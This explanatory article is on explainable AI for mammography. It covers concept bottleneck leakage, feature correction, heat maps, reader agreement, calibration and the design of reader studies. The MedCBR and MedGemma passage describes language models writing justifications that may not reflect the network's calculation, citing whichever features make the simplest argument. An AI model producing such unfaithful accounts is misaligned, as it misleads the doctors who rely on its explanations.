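A bottleneck guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the numbers in the feature layer, but those numbers may measure more than their names describe. Most bottlenecks pass on each feature as a probability, such as 0.62 for "circumscribed" (a soft feature), rather than as a yes or no (a hard feature). Soft features can carry extra information about the diagnosis, a problem known as leakage.

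In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5, then trained a network to output the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two probabilities. It was right 69% of the time rather than the expected 50%, even though every remaining digit was neither a 4 nor a 5.

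This worked because the probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far it lies from the network's boundary between 4s and everything else. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the probability contains some information about the digit's appearance. The team found that the probability followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that this direction alone could separate odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Even meaningless features, defined by random boundaries, leaked information in this way, and using more of them leaked more information.

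Their other experiment is closer to a radiologist's problem, because the list of features omits something important. The correct answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent features were present, but the bottleneck had outputs for only two of them. Someone who knows only those two can be certain of the answer when they match but must guess when they differ, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two feature outputs also carried information about the missing feature, predicting it with an AUROC of about 0.75.

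A mammography network could do the same. It might give "circumscribed" a probability of 0.97 for one mass and 0.58 for another, and the screen would show the same word for both. If values near 0.6 tended to occur with suspicious calcifications that the list omits, the network could diagnose only the second mass as malignant. The radiologist would not find the reason among the displayed features.

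Later definitions make leakage measurable. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts a feature as leaking information about the diagnosis if

I(predicted feature; diagnosis) > I(true feature; diagnosis)

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much information the soft features add about the diagnosis once the hard ones are known. In the digit experiment, the true features contain no information about the correct answer, so everything the second network learned from the probabilities was leakage.

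### Can designers stop the leakage?

Rounding every probability to yes or no greatly limits how much extra information the features can carry. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage specifically to soft features (unrounded probabilities), because they preserve some of the structure of the original image. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a moderate number of hard (yes-or-no) features could also reveal more than expected, even if the features were meaningless. Twenty yes-or-no answers allow about a million combinations, enough to describe an image in some detail.

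Changing the training helps only partly. The network in the digit experiment learned its features without being trained on the odd-or-even task, and they still leaked information. Mahinpei and colleagues also added an extra unnamed slot to the bottleneck for missing information, but it did not reliably capture the missing feature, and the named features stayed contaminated. Another method makes the features statistically uncorrelated, but uncorrelated features can still depend on each other.

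Independent training protects better against leakage, because f learns from the correct yes-or-no features and cannot learn what a value of 0.58 might mean. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) concludes that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that meets all the paper's criteria. In the bird experiment, however, it got 24.0% of the species wrong, compared with 19.9% for joint training, so some of joint training's accuracy may have come from leakage.

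*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) takes a stricter approach and does not train f. Each diagnosis has a list of associated features, which determine its score. Two diagnoses can then differ in score only because of features that belong to one and not the other. If one diagnosis has no features that the other lacks, the model cannot distinguish it when it is the right answer. The paper claims that this approach eliminates leakage from soft features. Under this rule, a mammography model would be unable to detect a cancer that looks benign in every listed respect.

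*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues for tolerating some leakage, partly because a model limited to an incomplete list of features can be much less accurate. This is reasonable if the aim is the best diagnosis. But a radiologist trying to check the diagnosis isn't shown the extra information that keeps the model accurate.

A network can also predict a named feature from evidence other than the feature itself. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used heat maps to see which parts of a photograph influenced the predicted bird attributes. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. The labels may be part of the cause if, as in Koh and colleagues' work, every bird of a species was given the same attributes. A network can then recognize the species and infer the leg colour from it. Radiologists usually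 label each mammogram separately, so this shortcut should be less available, but a network could still infer "spiculated" from other signs of cancer.

Heat maps, however, are uncertain evidence of what the network used. In a mammography comparison that Pesapane and colleagues reviewed, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologist's box around the lesion in only 41% of cases. For two related methods, the figures were 30% and 35%. In the remaining cases, the maps may have been wrong, or the network may have used tissue outside the box.

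### What happens when a doctor corrects a feature?

With a bottleneck, a radiologist can correct a wrong feature and see the resulting diagnosis. Koh and colleagues simulated this by correcting some of the model's wrong features, and report that accuracy improved substantially. With side outputs, a correction changes only the word on the screen. In MVMT, it would change some of the inputs to the final classifier, but the four cancer scores would still reflect the network's original analysis of the images.

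Correcting one of the network's mistakes can make its diagnosis worse. For example, a cancerous mass might have a circumscribed margin, an irregular shape and high density. If the network detects only the high density, the invented formula gives a score of 1, or a 73% probability of cancer. The two mistakes partly cancel out, so if the radiologist corrects only the margin, the probability falls to 27%. If she also corrects the shape, it rises to 88%.

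Some designers therefore train models to limit the harm from corrections. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, examined whether such models respond better to corrections or merely respond less. They measured the loss, −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct diagnosis. Harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that make the prediction worse, counting the others as zero, and useful gain is the average decrease from those that improve it:

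loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

In the example, correcting only the margin causes a harm of 1.00, while correcting both features brings a gain of 0.19. A network with side outputs would have zero harm and zero useful gain, because corrections don't change its diagnosis.

The audit used one private collection of breast ultrasound images, Private250, and two public ones, BUSI647 and BUS-BRA. For BUS-BRA, a radiologist and a sonographer independently recorded six BI-RADS descriptors, including shape, margin and orientation, without seeing the pathology results. A senior colleague settled disagreements. The models were a variant of the bottleneck that represents each feature with several numbers instead of one.

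Lai and colleagues compared two training methods that simulate the corrections a doctor could make for each training image. One reduces the average loss across these corrections, and the other reduces the highest loss among them. The team trained 336 models on different combinations of the collections and tested every way of correcting one to five of the six descriptors. They gave both methods the same starting prediction so that only the response to corrections could differ.

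Worst-case training reduced the harm in all 21 comparisons, and in all 21 it gave up more useful gain than the harm it removed. These are the results for models trained and tested on the same collection:

| Collection | Harm removed | Useful gain lost | Resulting rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.0081 | 0.0173 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0202 | 0.0390 | 0.0188 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.0390 | 0.0731 | 0.0340 |

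The effects are small. A rise of 0.034 is equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.80 to about 0.77. The rise was as large as 0.179 on a collection the models had not trained on. In a further test with two corrected descriptors per patient, choosing the model with the lower harm reduced by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points the share of all cases in which corrections fixed a wrong diagnosis.

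The 21 comparisons share patients and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies would be. In the one independent test, with 146 cases, the loss rose by 0.0083, but the 95% interval ran from −0.0014 to 0.0206, which includes zero. The models were also poor at recognizing features. On BUS-BRA, always guessing the most common value would have been right more often than the models for every descriptor. This matters because worst-case training did net harm only where the models predicted features badly. The corrections also came from stored expert labels, while a radiologist at work would choose which features to correct and would sometimes be wrong.

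Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern with birds. For all 80 sets of attributes they tried, a training penalty on harmful corrections reduced harm but made the predictions worse. Most of this decline was present before anyone corrected anything. Shrinking an ordinary model's response to corrections, typically to about 13% of its original size, reduced the harm just as much as the penalty did and gave better predictions.

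### Designs made for breast images

Several designs tie the answer to evidence that a radiologist can inspect, without relying on a conventional list of features.

IAIA-BL (Interpretable AI Algorithm for Breast Lesions) compares parts of a mass with stored examples of spiculated, indistinct and circumscribed margins. It scores each margin type by similarity to these examples and calculates the cancer score from the margin scores. The radiologist sees the stored example beside the matching part of the new mass and can judge whether the two edges look alike. This is a stronger check than the word "spiculated" alone, although the network's measure of similarity may still respond to something other than the edge. Pesapane and colleagues cite an external test by Moffett and colleagues, who found that the network still responded to the relevant parts of lesions at new sites, even though its AUROC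 fell on some of the tasks.

AsymMirai is a simplified counterpart of Mirai, a network that estimates a woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next one to five years. It bases its estimate on how much corresponding areas of the left and right breasts differ. The display can show where the difference is greatest, but the radiologist may not see what makes the two areas different, because the comparison uses the network's internal description of the tissue. According to Pesapane and colleagues, AsymMirai approximates Mirai's short-term predictions. Its developers also analysed women for whom it highlighted a consistent area from year to year.

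A difference between the left and right breasts probably explains less about long-term risk than about short-term risk. Pesapane and colleagues report that Klanecek and colleagues found a risk model relied on small, lesion-like areas when cancer was up to about a year away. For cancers more than three years away, the model relied on general characteristics such as density, which usually affect both breasts.

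MedCBR, the system that Harmanani and colleagues built, produces the most readable explanation of the three. It displays BI-RADS features and a written argument that relates them to the guidelines. During training, a language model turns each image's features and diagnosis into a short report, and the image network learns to match images with their reports while also predicting the features and the diagnosis. For a new patient, the system works as follows, where h is the network's summary of the image:

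diagnosis = q(h), features = g(h), text = R(diagnosis, features, guideline)

This is the side-output design with text added. The diagnosis comes directly from the image summary, and a second language model receives the finished diagnosis and has to justify it. In one of the published cases, the network detected microlobulated margins, which are suspicious, but according to the text, the other features made a benign growth more likely. Pathology confirmed that it was benign. But the language model already had the network's cancer score when it wrote the text, so the way the text weighs the evidence may not resemble anything in the network's calculation.

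MedCBR was more accurate than the bottleneck versions of the same network:

| Version | AUROC, mammography | AUROC, ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.824 | 0.935 |
| Bottleneck | 0.818 | 0.918 |
| Bottleneck with guideline reports | 0.831 | 0.920 |
| Side outputs | 0.832 | 0.936 |
| Side outputs with guideline reports (MedCBR) | 0.840 | 0.942 |

With the guideline reports, removing the bottleneck improved performance by 0.009 on mammograms and 0.022 on ultrasound images. The full system outperformed the network that only diagnosed by 0.016 on mammograms and 0.007 on ultrasound images. On mammograms, the full system found 78.7% of the cancers and cleared 76.0% of the benign cases, compared with 90.8% and 52.3% for radiologists, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

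One radiologist also rated the texts for 20 cases. MedCBR's mammography texts scored 95.2% for interpreting individual features correctly, 87.5% for combining them coherently and 80.0% for assigning the right BI-RADS category. The texts from MedGemma, a general medical model with no separate feature detector, scored 100% on all three, but the model detected only 45% of the cancers. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that texts from such models may include whichever features make the simplest argument, whether or not the image supports them. A high rating is therefore not evidence that a text is faithful, or even that the diagnosis is right.

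### Which concepts do mammography networks contain?

A network may respond to radiologists' concepts even if nobody built it to display them. In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts inside Mammo-CLIP, a model trained on mammograms and radiology reports. They recorded how strongly each neuron (internal unit) responded to thousands of mammograms. They then used Mammo-CLIP itself to score how well each of 763 terms matched each image, and labelled each neuron with the term whose scores best fitted its responses.

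Of the 763 terms, 369 concerned mammography and 394 were unrelated words for comparison. The team counted a term as learned if its similarity to a neuron was at least that layer's average, a fairly low bar. By this measure the model had learned 298 terms, about 240 of them related to mammography. An otherwise similar network trained on everyday photographs matched fewer mammography terms, and its labels included "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet".

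After the team removed near-duplicates, 54 mammography terms remained that the model had missed. Missing 24 of them is less concerning because they belong to ultrasound or MRI and describe things that a mammogram cannot show. But six involved architectural distortion, an important sign of cancer that may have been rare in the training images.

The labels can also be more specific than what the neurons detect. One neuron's five best labels all contained the word "calcification", and the images that activated it most showed calcifications. A radiologist could confirm three of the labels. The fourth, "secretory calcification", did not appear in those images, and nobody can identify the fifth, "stable calcification", from a single examination. The neuron probably responded to calcifications in general.

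After Salahuddin and colleagues trained the model further to detect suspicious calcifications, its last layer matched seven terms for the shape of calcifications instead of four. The new terms were mostly for benign types, such as "eggshell" and "skin calcification", and the layer no longer matched "amorphous calcification", a suspicious type. Yet the retrained model had an AUROC of 0.975 for suspicious calcifications. The researchers measured how closely neurons match terms, which does not show that those neurons affect the diagnosis. To test that, they would have to switch off the neurons labelled "calcification" and see whether the output changes.

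## How often are the displayed features right?

In 2019, Kyono and colleagues tested MVMT's features on one mammogram at a time, treating the radiologist's record as the correct answer.

| Output | AUROC for each answer |
|---|---|
| Sign | Spiculated mass 0.860, distortion 0.771, none 0.720, circumscribed mass 0.701, asymmetrical density 0.641, microcalcification 0.621 |
| Suspicion | Malignant 0.835, suspicious 0.723, normal 0.672, benign 0.668, probably benign 0.657 |
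| Conspicuity | Barely visible 0.748, clearly visible 0.694, not visible 0.685, visible but not clear 0.575 |

Each AUROC measures how often the network ranks a mammogram with a particular answer above one without it. It does so 86% of the time for a spiculated mass, but only 62% for microcalcifications and 58% for "visible but not clear".

The screen shows only the answer with the highest number, and Kyono and colleagues do not report how often that answer matched the radiologist's. An AUROC of 0.860 does not mean that it was right 86% of the time. They do give the displayed answers and the radiologist's for six images, the two views of the affected breast in patients A, B and C. The sign matched in four of the six, the conspicuity in four and the level of suspicion in none. All six density estimates were too high, by 9 to 21 percentage points, but we can't estimate the average from three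 selected patients.

The network's density estimates were off by 14 points on average across all the test patients. Densities in the dataset had a mean of 38.2% and a standard deviation of 20.7 points. If they followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, guessing 38% for every woman would be off by about 16.5 points on average, only slightly worse than the network.

### Why calcifications may be hard for a network

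Microcalcifications had the lowest score of the six signs, probably because the team shrank the mammograms. If a mammogram covers 24 by 30 centimetres, each pixel of the smaller version covers about a quarter of a millimetre. Microcalcifications are often less than a millimetre across, so a speck would fill a few pixels at most and lose most of its shape. Kyono and colleagues did not test this explanation by training the same network on larger images.

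Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of image size in a different kind of system, MammoSeek. It uses a multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text, and can magnify parts of the mammogram before describing them. Without the zoom, the system almost never recognized calcifications.

Even when magnified, a cluster of specks appeared as a white blob resembling a mass, because the usual contrast setting cuts off the brightest shades. The specks became distinct only after the team added a view that kept the full range of brightness.

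### Several features at once

MVMT displays four features for each of four images, or 16 answers per examination. If each answer were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, all four answers for one image would be right 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and all 16 would be right 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). Real errors tend to occur together, because the answers for an image come from the same internal layer, so the share of examinations with all 16 answers right would probably be higher. It could not exceed 90%, and would reach that only if all 16 answers were wrong in the same examinations.

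Radiologists, too, can agree on individual features more often than on a whole description. In *Histological Patterns and Mammographic Presentation of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*, two radiologists described 141 cancers of a type that often looks subtle. They agreed 45% to 95% of the time on whether a particular appearance was present, depending on the appearance, but agreed on the whole description in only 23% of cases. Many AI tests cannot show how often a complete description is right. *Mammo-FM* (2025), for instance, treats each finding as a separate yes-or-no task.

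Rare features cause a further difficulty. The public VinDr-Mammo collection has 20,000 mammograms, according to Salahuddin and colleagues. *Region-Grounded Vision-Language Learning for Detection-Guided Mammographic Lesion Classification* (2026) counts 453 calcification cases in it, excluding those with missing data, which suggests a rate of about 23 per 1,000 mammograms.

A network that detects calcifications with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would have an AUROC of about 0.88 if its scores follow bell-shaped curves. In 1,000 mammograms, it would correctly label 18 of the 23 with calcifications but also falsely label 195 of the 977 without, so only about one label in 12 would be right. A stricter cut-off, with 95% specificity, would leave 12 correct labels and 49 false ones. About one label in five would then be right, but the network would miss nearly half of the mammograms with calcifications.

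MVMT has no separate cut-off for each sign. It shows the answer with the highest number, which tends to favour common answers. This limits false labels for rare findings but makes those findings easier to miss. For example, the screen showed "none" for Patient B's calcifications.

### Radiologists disagree about the labels

The "correct" features in these tests are radiologists' opinions. A biopsy can show whether a mass is cancer, but no laboratory test can show whether its margin deserves the word "indistinct". Researchers measure how well readers agree with a statistic called kappa:

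kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (2006), five radiologists described 94 lesions that had all been biopsied. In *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* (Zarcaro, Santonocito and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists described 462 lesions in women who had received an injected contrast agent. The 2024 figures below come from that study's low-energy images, which are comparable to ordinary mammograms.

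| What the radiologists judged | Kappa, 2006 | Kappa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | – | 0.82 |
| Mass | – | 0.62 |
| Asymmetry | – | 0.53 |
| Architectural distortion | – | 0.50 |
| Shape of a mass | 0.48 | – |
| Margin of a mass | 0.48 | – |
| Density of a mass | 0.18 | – |
| Distribution of calcifications | 0.50 | – |
| Description of calcifications | 0.32 | – |
| Breast density, A to D | – | 0.57 |
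| Overall BI-RADS category | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Radiologists agree well on whether calcifications are present but much less well on what they look like, even though their appearance indicates the risk. The readers in the 2024 study also knew where each lesion was, so they might agree less if they had to find it first.

Conspicuity has had less attention. Zarcaro and colleagues measured agreement on it only for the images that highlight the contrast agent, where kappa was 0.52 overall and 0.36 for malignant lesions. Those images differ too much from ordinary mammograms to set a standard for MVMT, but the results suggest that whether a lesion is "clearly visible" depends a good deal on the reader.

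Disagreement between radiologists limits the score that even a perfect network can reach. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 mammograms truly contain architectural distortion, and a radiologist records it in 80 of these and, by mistake, in 45 of the other 900. Two radiologists who made errors independently at these rates would agree on 88% of the mammograms. Because distortion is rare, chance alone would produce 78% agreement, so kappa would be 0.46, close to the 0.50 in the table.

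Suppose that researchers use one radiologist's record to test a network that is always right. The network detects the 80 real distortions among the 125 recorded, or 64%. It detects no distortion in 855 of the 875 mammograms recorded as free of distortion, or 97.7%. If it outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of these two percentages, 0.81. The researchers would count 65 of its correct answers as errors.

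A network can raise its score by learning the radiologists' habits. If they regularly mistake a certain pattern of crossing tissue for distortion, a network trained on their records can learn the same mistake, and the test will count it as correct. A high score therefore shows that the network agrees with radiologists, but not necessarily that the features it displays are right.

Reader disagreement probably cannot explain MVMT's low score for microcalcifications, since radiologists agree on these most. It more plausibly explains the weak result on asymmetrical density.

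The density labels are also uncertain. In *Inter-observer agreement in visual analogue scale assessment of percentage breast density*, Sergeant, Wilson and colleagues (2013) asked 12 experienced readers to mark 120 cases on a 0–100% scale like the one behind MVMT's labels. The average difference was less than a percentage point for one pair of readers, but in another pair one reader consistently marked higher, by an average of 29 points. The largest gap for a single case was 68 points. MVMT's average error of 14 points therefore lies within the range of differences between people.

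*A comparison of five methods of measuring mammographic density* reports how closely 11 readers agreed when marking density on a scale. Their agreement was 0.82 when the analysis ignored each reader's general tendency to mark high or low, and 0.69 when it counted that tendency as disagreement. The readers ranked the women fairly similarly but used the scale differently. Researchers can reduce these differences by averaging two readers' marks, as this study did for its main analysis. If a network is trained on single readers' marks, its training data mixes different uses of the scale.

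### Newer systems

General-purpose language models can now describe a mammogram on request. Abbasian Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction*, compared four of them with three radiologists on images from 179 women. The models, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini-3.1 Pro, Sonnet-4.6 and Muse Spark, were current in early 2026, so later ones may do better. These are the results for ordinary mammograms:

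| Task | Three radiologists | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density, A to D | 37–68% correct | 51–57% correct |
| BI-RADS category, 1 to 5 | 57–67% correct | 31–45% correct |
| Biopsy or no biopsy | 85–90% correct | 61–75% correct |
| Cancer or benign, AUROC | 0.805–0.883 | 0.656–0.728 |

For the first three tasks, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with two other radiologists. One of the three readers matched those radiologists' density category in only 37% of cases, a lower rate than any of the models achieved. The models' density results look respectable partly because the human readers agreed so poorly with the reference.

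The team also gave the models a version of each image with the lesion outlined by hand. This made the models much better at judging whether a lesion was cancer. Their AUROC rose to 0.759–0.874, which overlaps with the radiologists' range, but their biopsy decisions did not improve significantly. The study did not test whether the models could name a margin, a shape or a type of calcification, which are the features a radiologist would most want to compare with the image.

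MammoSeek comes closer to such a test because it writes its findings in BI-RADS terms. It first examines all four views, then selects which lesions to magnify from a separate detector's list of possible ones. It checks whether a finding also appears in the other view of the same breast, assigns a category and writes a report. Ding and colleagues tested it on 444 examinations from EMBED, an American collection, and 375 from VinDr-Mammo.

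The main finding counted as correct if its type matched the annotation. For calcifications, the system also had to classify their appearance correctly as suspicious or typically benign. Any finding in a healthy breast counted as a false alarm.

| Version | Report F1, EMBED | Report F1, VinDr-Mammo | Lesion located, EMBED | Lesion located, VinDr-Mammo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zoom | 0.17 | 0.11 | 30% | 32% |
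| Zoom forced | 0.23 | 0.30 | 32% | 35% |
| Zoom where the system chooses | 0.24 | 0.38 | 35% | 43% |

A system would get an F1 score of 0.38 if, for example, 38% of the findings it reported were correct and it reported 38% of the real ones. That score is low for a display meant to help a doctor check a diagnosis, and the test was fairly lenient because it did not score the shape or margin of a mass.

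The location figures are low partly because MammoSeek recalled only about half of the abnormal breasts, and a breast it did not recall could not count as correctly located. If the recall and location figures cover the same breasts, MammoSeek found the right place in about 70% of the abnormal breasts it recalled in EMBED and about 84% of those in VinDr-Mammo.

The system was much better at diagnosis than at description, with an AUROC of 0.824 on EMBED and 0.818 on VinDr-Mammo. When the team removed the language model and kept only the image networks, the AUROC hardly changed (0.811 and 0.828), but the report score on VinDr-Mammo fell from 0.38 to 0.12. A good AUROC for cancer therefore doesn't show that the accompanying text is accurate.

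### Are heat maps more accurate?

A heat map marks a place instead of naming a finding, so researchers can test whether the place is right. Pesapane and colleagues report success rates of 30–41% from a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues, who also scored the maps on only the cancers the network had detected. The table shows how often the brightest point fell inside the radiologist's box.

| Method | All cases | Cancers the network detected |
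|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 41% | 41% |
| Eigen-CAM | 35% | 36% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30% | 31% |

The maps were hardly more accurate when the network had correctly detected the cancer, so a correct diagnosis was little evidence that the bright patch was in the right place. The maps still performed well above chance. If a box covered 5% of the breast, a random point would land inside it only 5% of the time.

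Other studies in the review report better figures. Mellado and colleagues found that the brightest point was in the right place in 64% of cases for one type of map and 56% for another. Camurdan and colleagues measured an overlap of 60–64% between their maps and the marked lesions. These studies used different networks, images and measures, so their figures do not show which method is best.

Some comparisons also give heat maps an advantage they would not have in a clinic. *Solving the Needle-in-a-Haystack Problem in Mammography Vision-Language Model with Differentiable Subset Sampling* (2026) uses the correct answer to generate its Grad-CAM maps. A radiologist would see the map for the network's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

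None of these percentages can be compared directly with the AUROCs for named features. A map can also mark the correct spot even if the network would have misclassified a spiculated mass as smooth.

### Can a radiologist trust the stated confidence?

A system that is often wrong about a feature could still be useful if it showed when its confidence was low. That confidence would have to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the features it displays with 80% confidence are right.

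The five radiologists in the *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* study came close to this standard when they judged the risk of cancer. The lesion was malignant in 6% of category 4A readings, 15% of 4B, 53% of 4C and 91% of category 5. The first three rates are within the ACR's ranges, and the last is just below its minimum of 95%. The radiologists were well calibrated as a group even though they often put the same lesion in different categories.

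Kyono and colleagues did not test whether MVMT's confidence was calibrated, although their idea of checking only the uncertain features depends on it. There is reason to doubt that it was, because MVMT was trained with a focal loss, which favors understated confidence. If 90% of many similar images have a certain yes-or-no feature, the usual loss, −log p, is lowest on average when the network outputs 0.90, but MVMT's focal loss is lowest at about 0.69. Averaging over 100 altered copies of each mammogram can also make extreme outputs more moderate. Memorizing the training images, however, makes a network overconfident. Without a test, nobody can know which effect is stronger, and the balance could differ from one feature to another.

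Chegini and Mahloojifar (2025), in *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information*, note that the probabilities from ordinary networks are often poorly calibrated. They ran their network repeatedly on each image, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time, and averaged the results. If p is the average probability of cancer, they measured the uncertainty as

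H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H is 0 when the network is certain, 0.47 when p, its estimated probability of malignancy, is 10%, and 1 when p is 50%. Ranges of H were converted into BI-RADS categories. Judged against pathology, the network's F1 scores for categories 2, 3 and 5 were 59–73%, compared with 43–48% for the radiologists' original categories. H measures uncertainty only about whether the mass is malignant, so a radiologist who doubts the word "spiculated" would need a separate figure for the margin.

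Ding and colleagues describe language models as poorly calibrated when asked for probabilities, so asking a model how sure it is would not solve the problem. For that reason, they left MammoSeek's recall decision to a formula they fitted to 1,812 examinations with known outcomes. The formula adjusts the decision to recall a woman, but not the confidence in each finding.

Confidence that is accurate in one hospital may also be wrong in another. Ding and colleagues set the cut-off for an existing cancer network on American mammograms, then applied the same cut-off to VinDr-Mammo. The network ranked breasts as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.80, but its scores had shifted. The share of abnormal breasts recalled fell from 45% to 24%, while specificity rose from 90% to 99%. The confidence shown beside a feature could shift in the same way, so a hospital would need to check it on its own patients,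 separately for each feature.

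## How can a study show that an explanation helps?

An explanation may list accurate features without changing a doctor's decision, or prompt a useful second look at the image even though some of its features are wrong. Researchers can use a reader study to test whether an explanation helps. Doctors interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions, and the researchers score their readings against known answers. The choice of conditions determines whether the study can measure the effect of the explanation.

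### Four conditions to compare

Ideally, radiologists would read mammograms in four ways:

| Condition | What the radiologist sees beside the mammogram | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | Baseline |
| Answer alone | The AI's diagnosis | Effect of the AI |
| Answer with features | The diagnosis and the features | Effect of adding the explanation |
| Features alone | The features, without a diagnosis | Value of the features on their own |

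A study can isolate the effect of the explanation only by comparing readers' accuracy when they see the AI's answer alone with their accuracy when they also see the features behind it. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time unaided, 76% with the AI's answer, and still 76% when they also see the features. A study without the answer-alone condition would find that the explainable AI improved accuracy by 6 points, although the whole gain came from the answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that found this pattern. AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing to the effect of the AI's predictions alone.

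The two displays also have to be identical apart from the features. If the one with features also marks the lesion or shows the AI's confidence, either addition could explain an improvement.

The "features alone" condition shows whether the findings help a radiologist who does not know the AI's conclusion. The test is imperfect because anyone who reads "spiculated mass" can guess the diagnosis. MVMT's level of suspicion would reveal even more, so researchers would have to leave it off the screen.

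### Why average accuracy can mislead

A reader's overall accuracy with an AI is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, a is the reader's accuracy on those cases, and b is the reader's accuracy on the rest. The formula simply counts the two groups separately. If the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the reader is right in 85% of these, that makes 680 correct answers. If the reader is right in 40% of the other 200, that adds 80. The total is 760, or 76%.

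Now suppose that an explanation only makes the AI more persuasive, so readers agree with it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. If the only possible answers are "cancer" and "no cancer", a reader who agrees with the AI is right only when the AI is right. So a rises to 90% and b falls to 35%. Overall accuracy rises by 3 points to 79%, even though the readers catch fewer of the AI's errors.

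An explanation that helped them catch errors could produce the same average:

| Display | a | b | Agreement with the AI | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 85% | 40% | 80% | 76% |
| With an explanation that only persuades | 90% | 35% | 85% | 79% |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 85% | 55% | 77% | 79% |

If an explanation raises radiologists' agreement with the AI by d points both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1), where p is the share of cases the AI gets right. Persuasion alone therefore raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than half the time. A study has to report the change in agreement separately for cases the AI gets right (a) and cases it gets wrong (b) to show whether the explanation did more than persuade.

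A mammogram study should split b again, into the cancers the AI missed and the healthy women it flagged, because following the AI delays treatment in the first group and causes unnecessary recalls in the second.

A study needs to measure a and b, not just the rate of agreement. *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that earlier research concentrated on getting people to follow the advice more often. But *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same rate of agreement can occur with quite different accuracies. If an AI is right 80% of the time and readers follow it in 90% of cases, the readers could be right 90% of the time (if they overrule only its errors) or 70% (if they overrule only its correct answers).

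It also helps to know how well the AI would do alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares how well people do with an AI's help to how well the human alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two would do. In the example, the AI alone is right 80% of the time, so readers who reach 79% would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

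Mishra and colleagues found this kind of persuasion in a preregistered online experiment. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that analysed the photographs and the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments, a written explanation or both. The separate assessments and the written explanations each made participants follow the combined advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right in 75% of cases. At that rate, a 10-point rise in agreement, equal for right and wrong advice, would add 5 points to participants' average accuracy, so a display that only persuades would look like a success if judged by the average alone.

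The AI was equally accurate whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants still followed it more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, and seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. Kyono and colleagues hope that radiologists will question a diagnosis when the features don't match it. If radiologists behave like these participants, they may instead overlook a mismatch and take a match as confirmation. For MVMT's patient B, that would have meant accepting a diagnosis that missed a cancer. But radiologists know far more about mammograms than most people know about car prices, so they may react differently.

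### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Researchers can measure it more directly if they record each reader's answer before and after the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names four outcomes:

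| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |

If the first answer already matches the advice, the final answer does not reveal whether the reader relied on the AI.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports such results for professionals on a dermatology task. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only about 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer about 85% of the time. Despite this caution, misleading advice reduced their accuracy on the affected cases from 51.0% to 43.9%. Without the 51.0% baseline, the 43.9% could just mean that the cases were hard.

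Asking readers for their own answer first also has disadvantages. Once they have given one, they may be less willing to change their minds than they would be in a clinic that displays the AI's answer immediately. They also look at the image a second time, which could improve their answers even without the AI.

### Choosing the cases

About 9 in 1,000 women screened by the NHS have cancer, so a reader study would need thousands of ordinary examinations to include enough cancers. Researchers therefore usually add examinations that show cancer. Readers who expect many cancers may call more images suspicious than they would at work.

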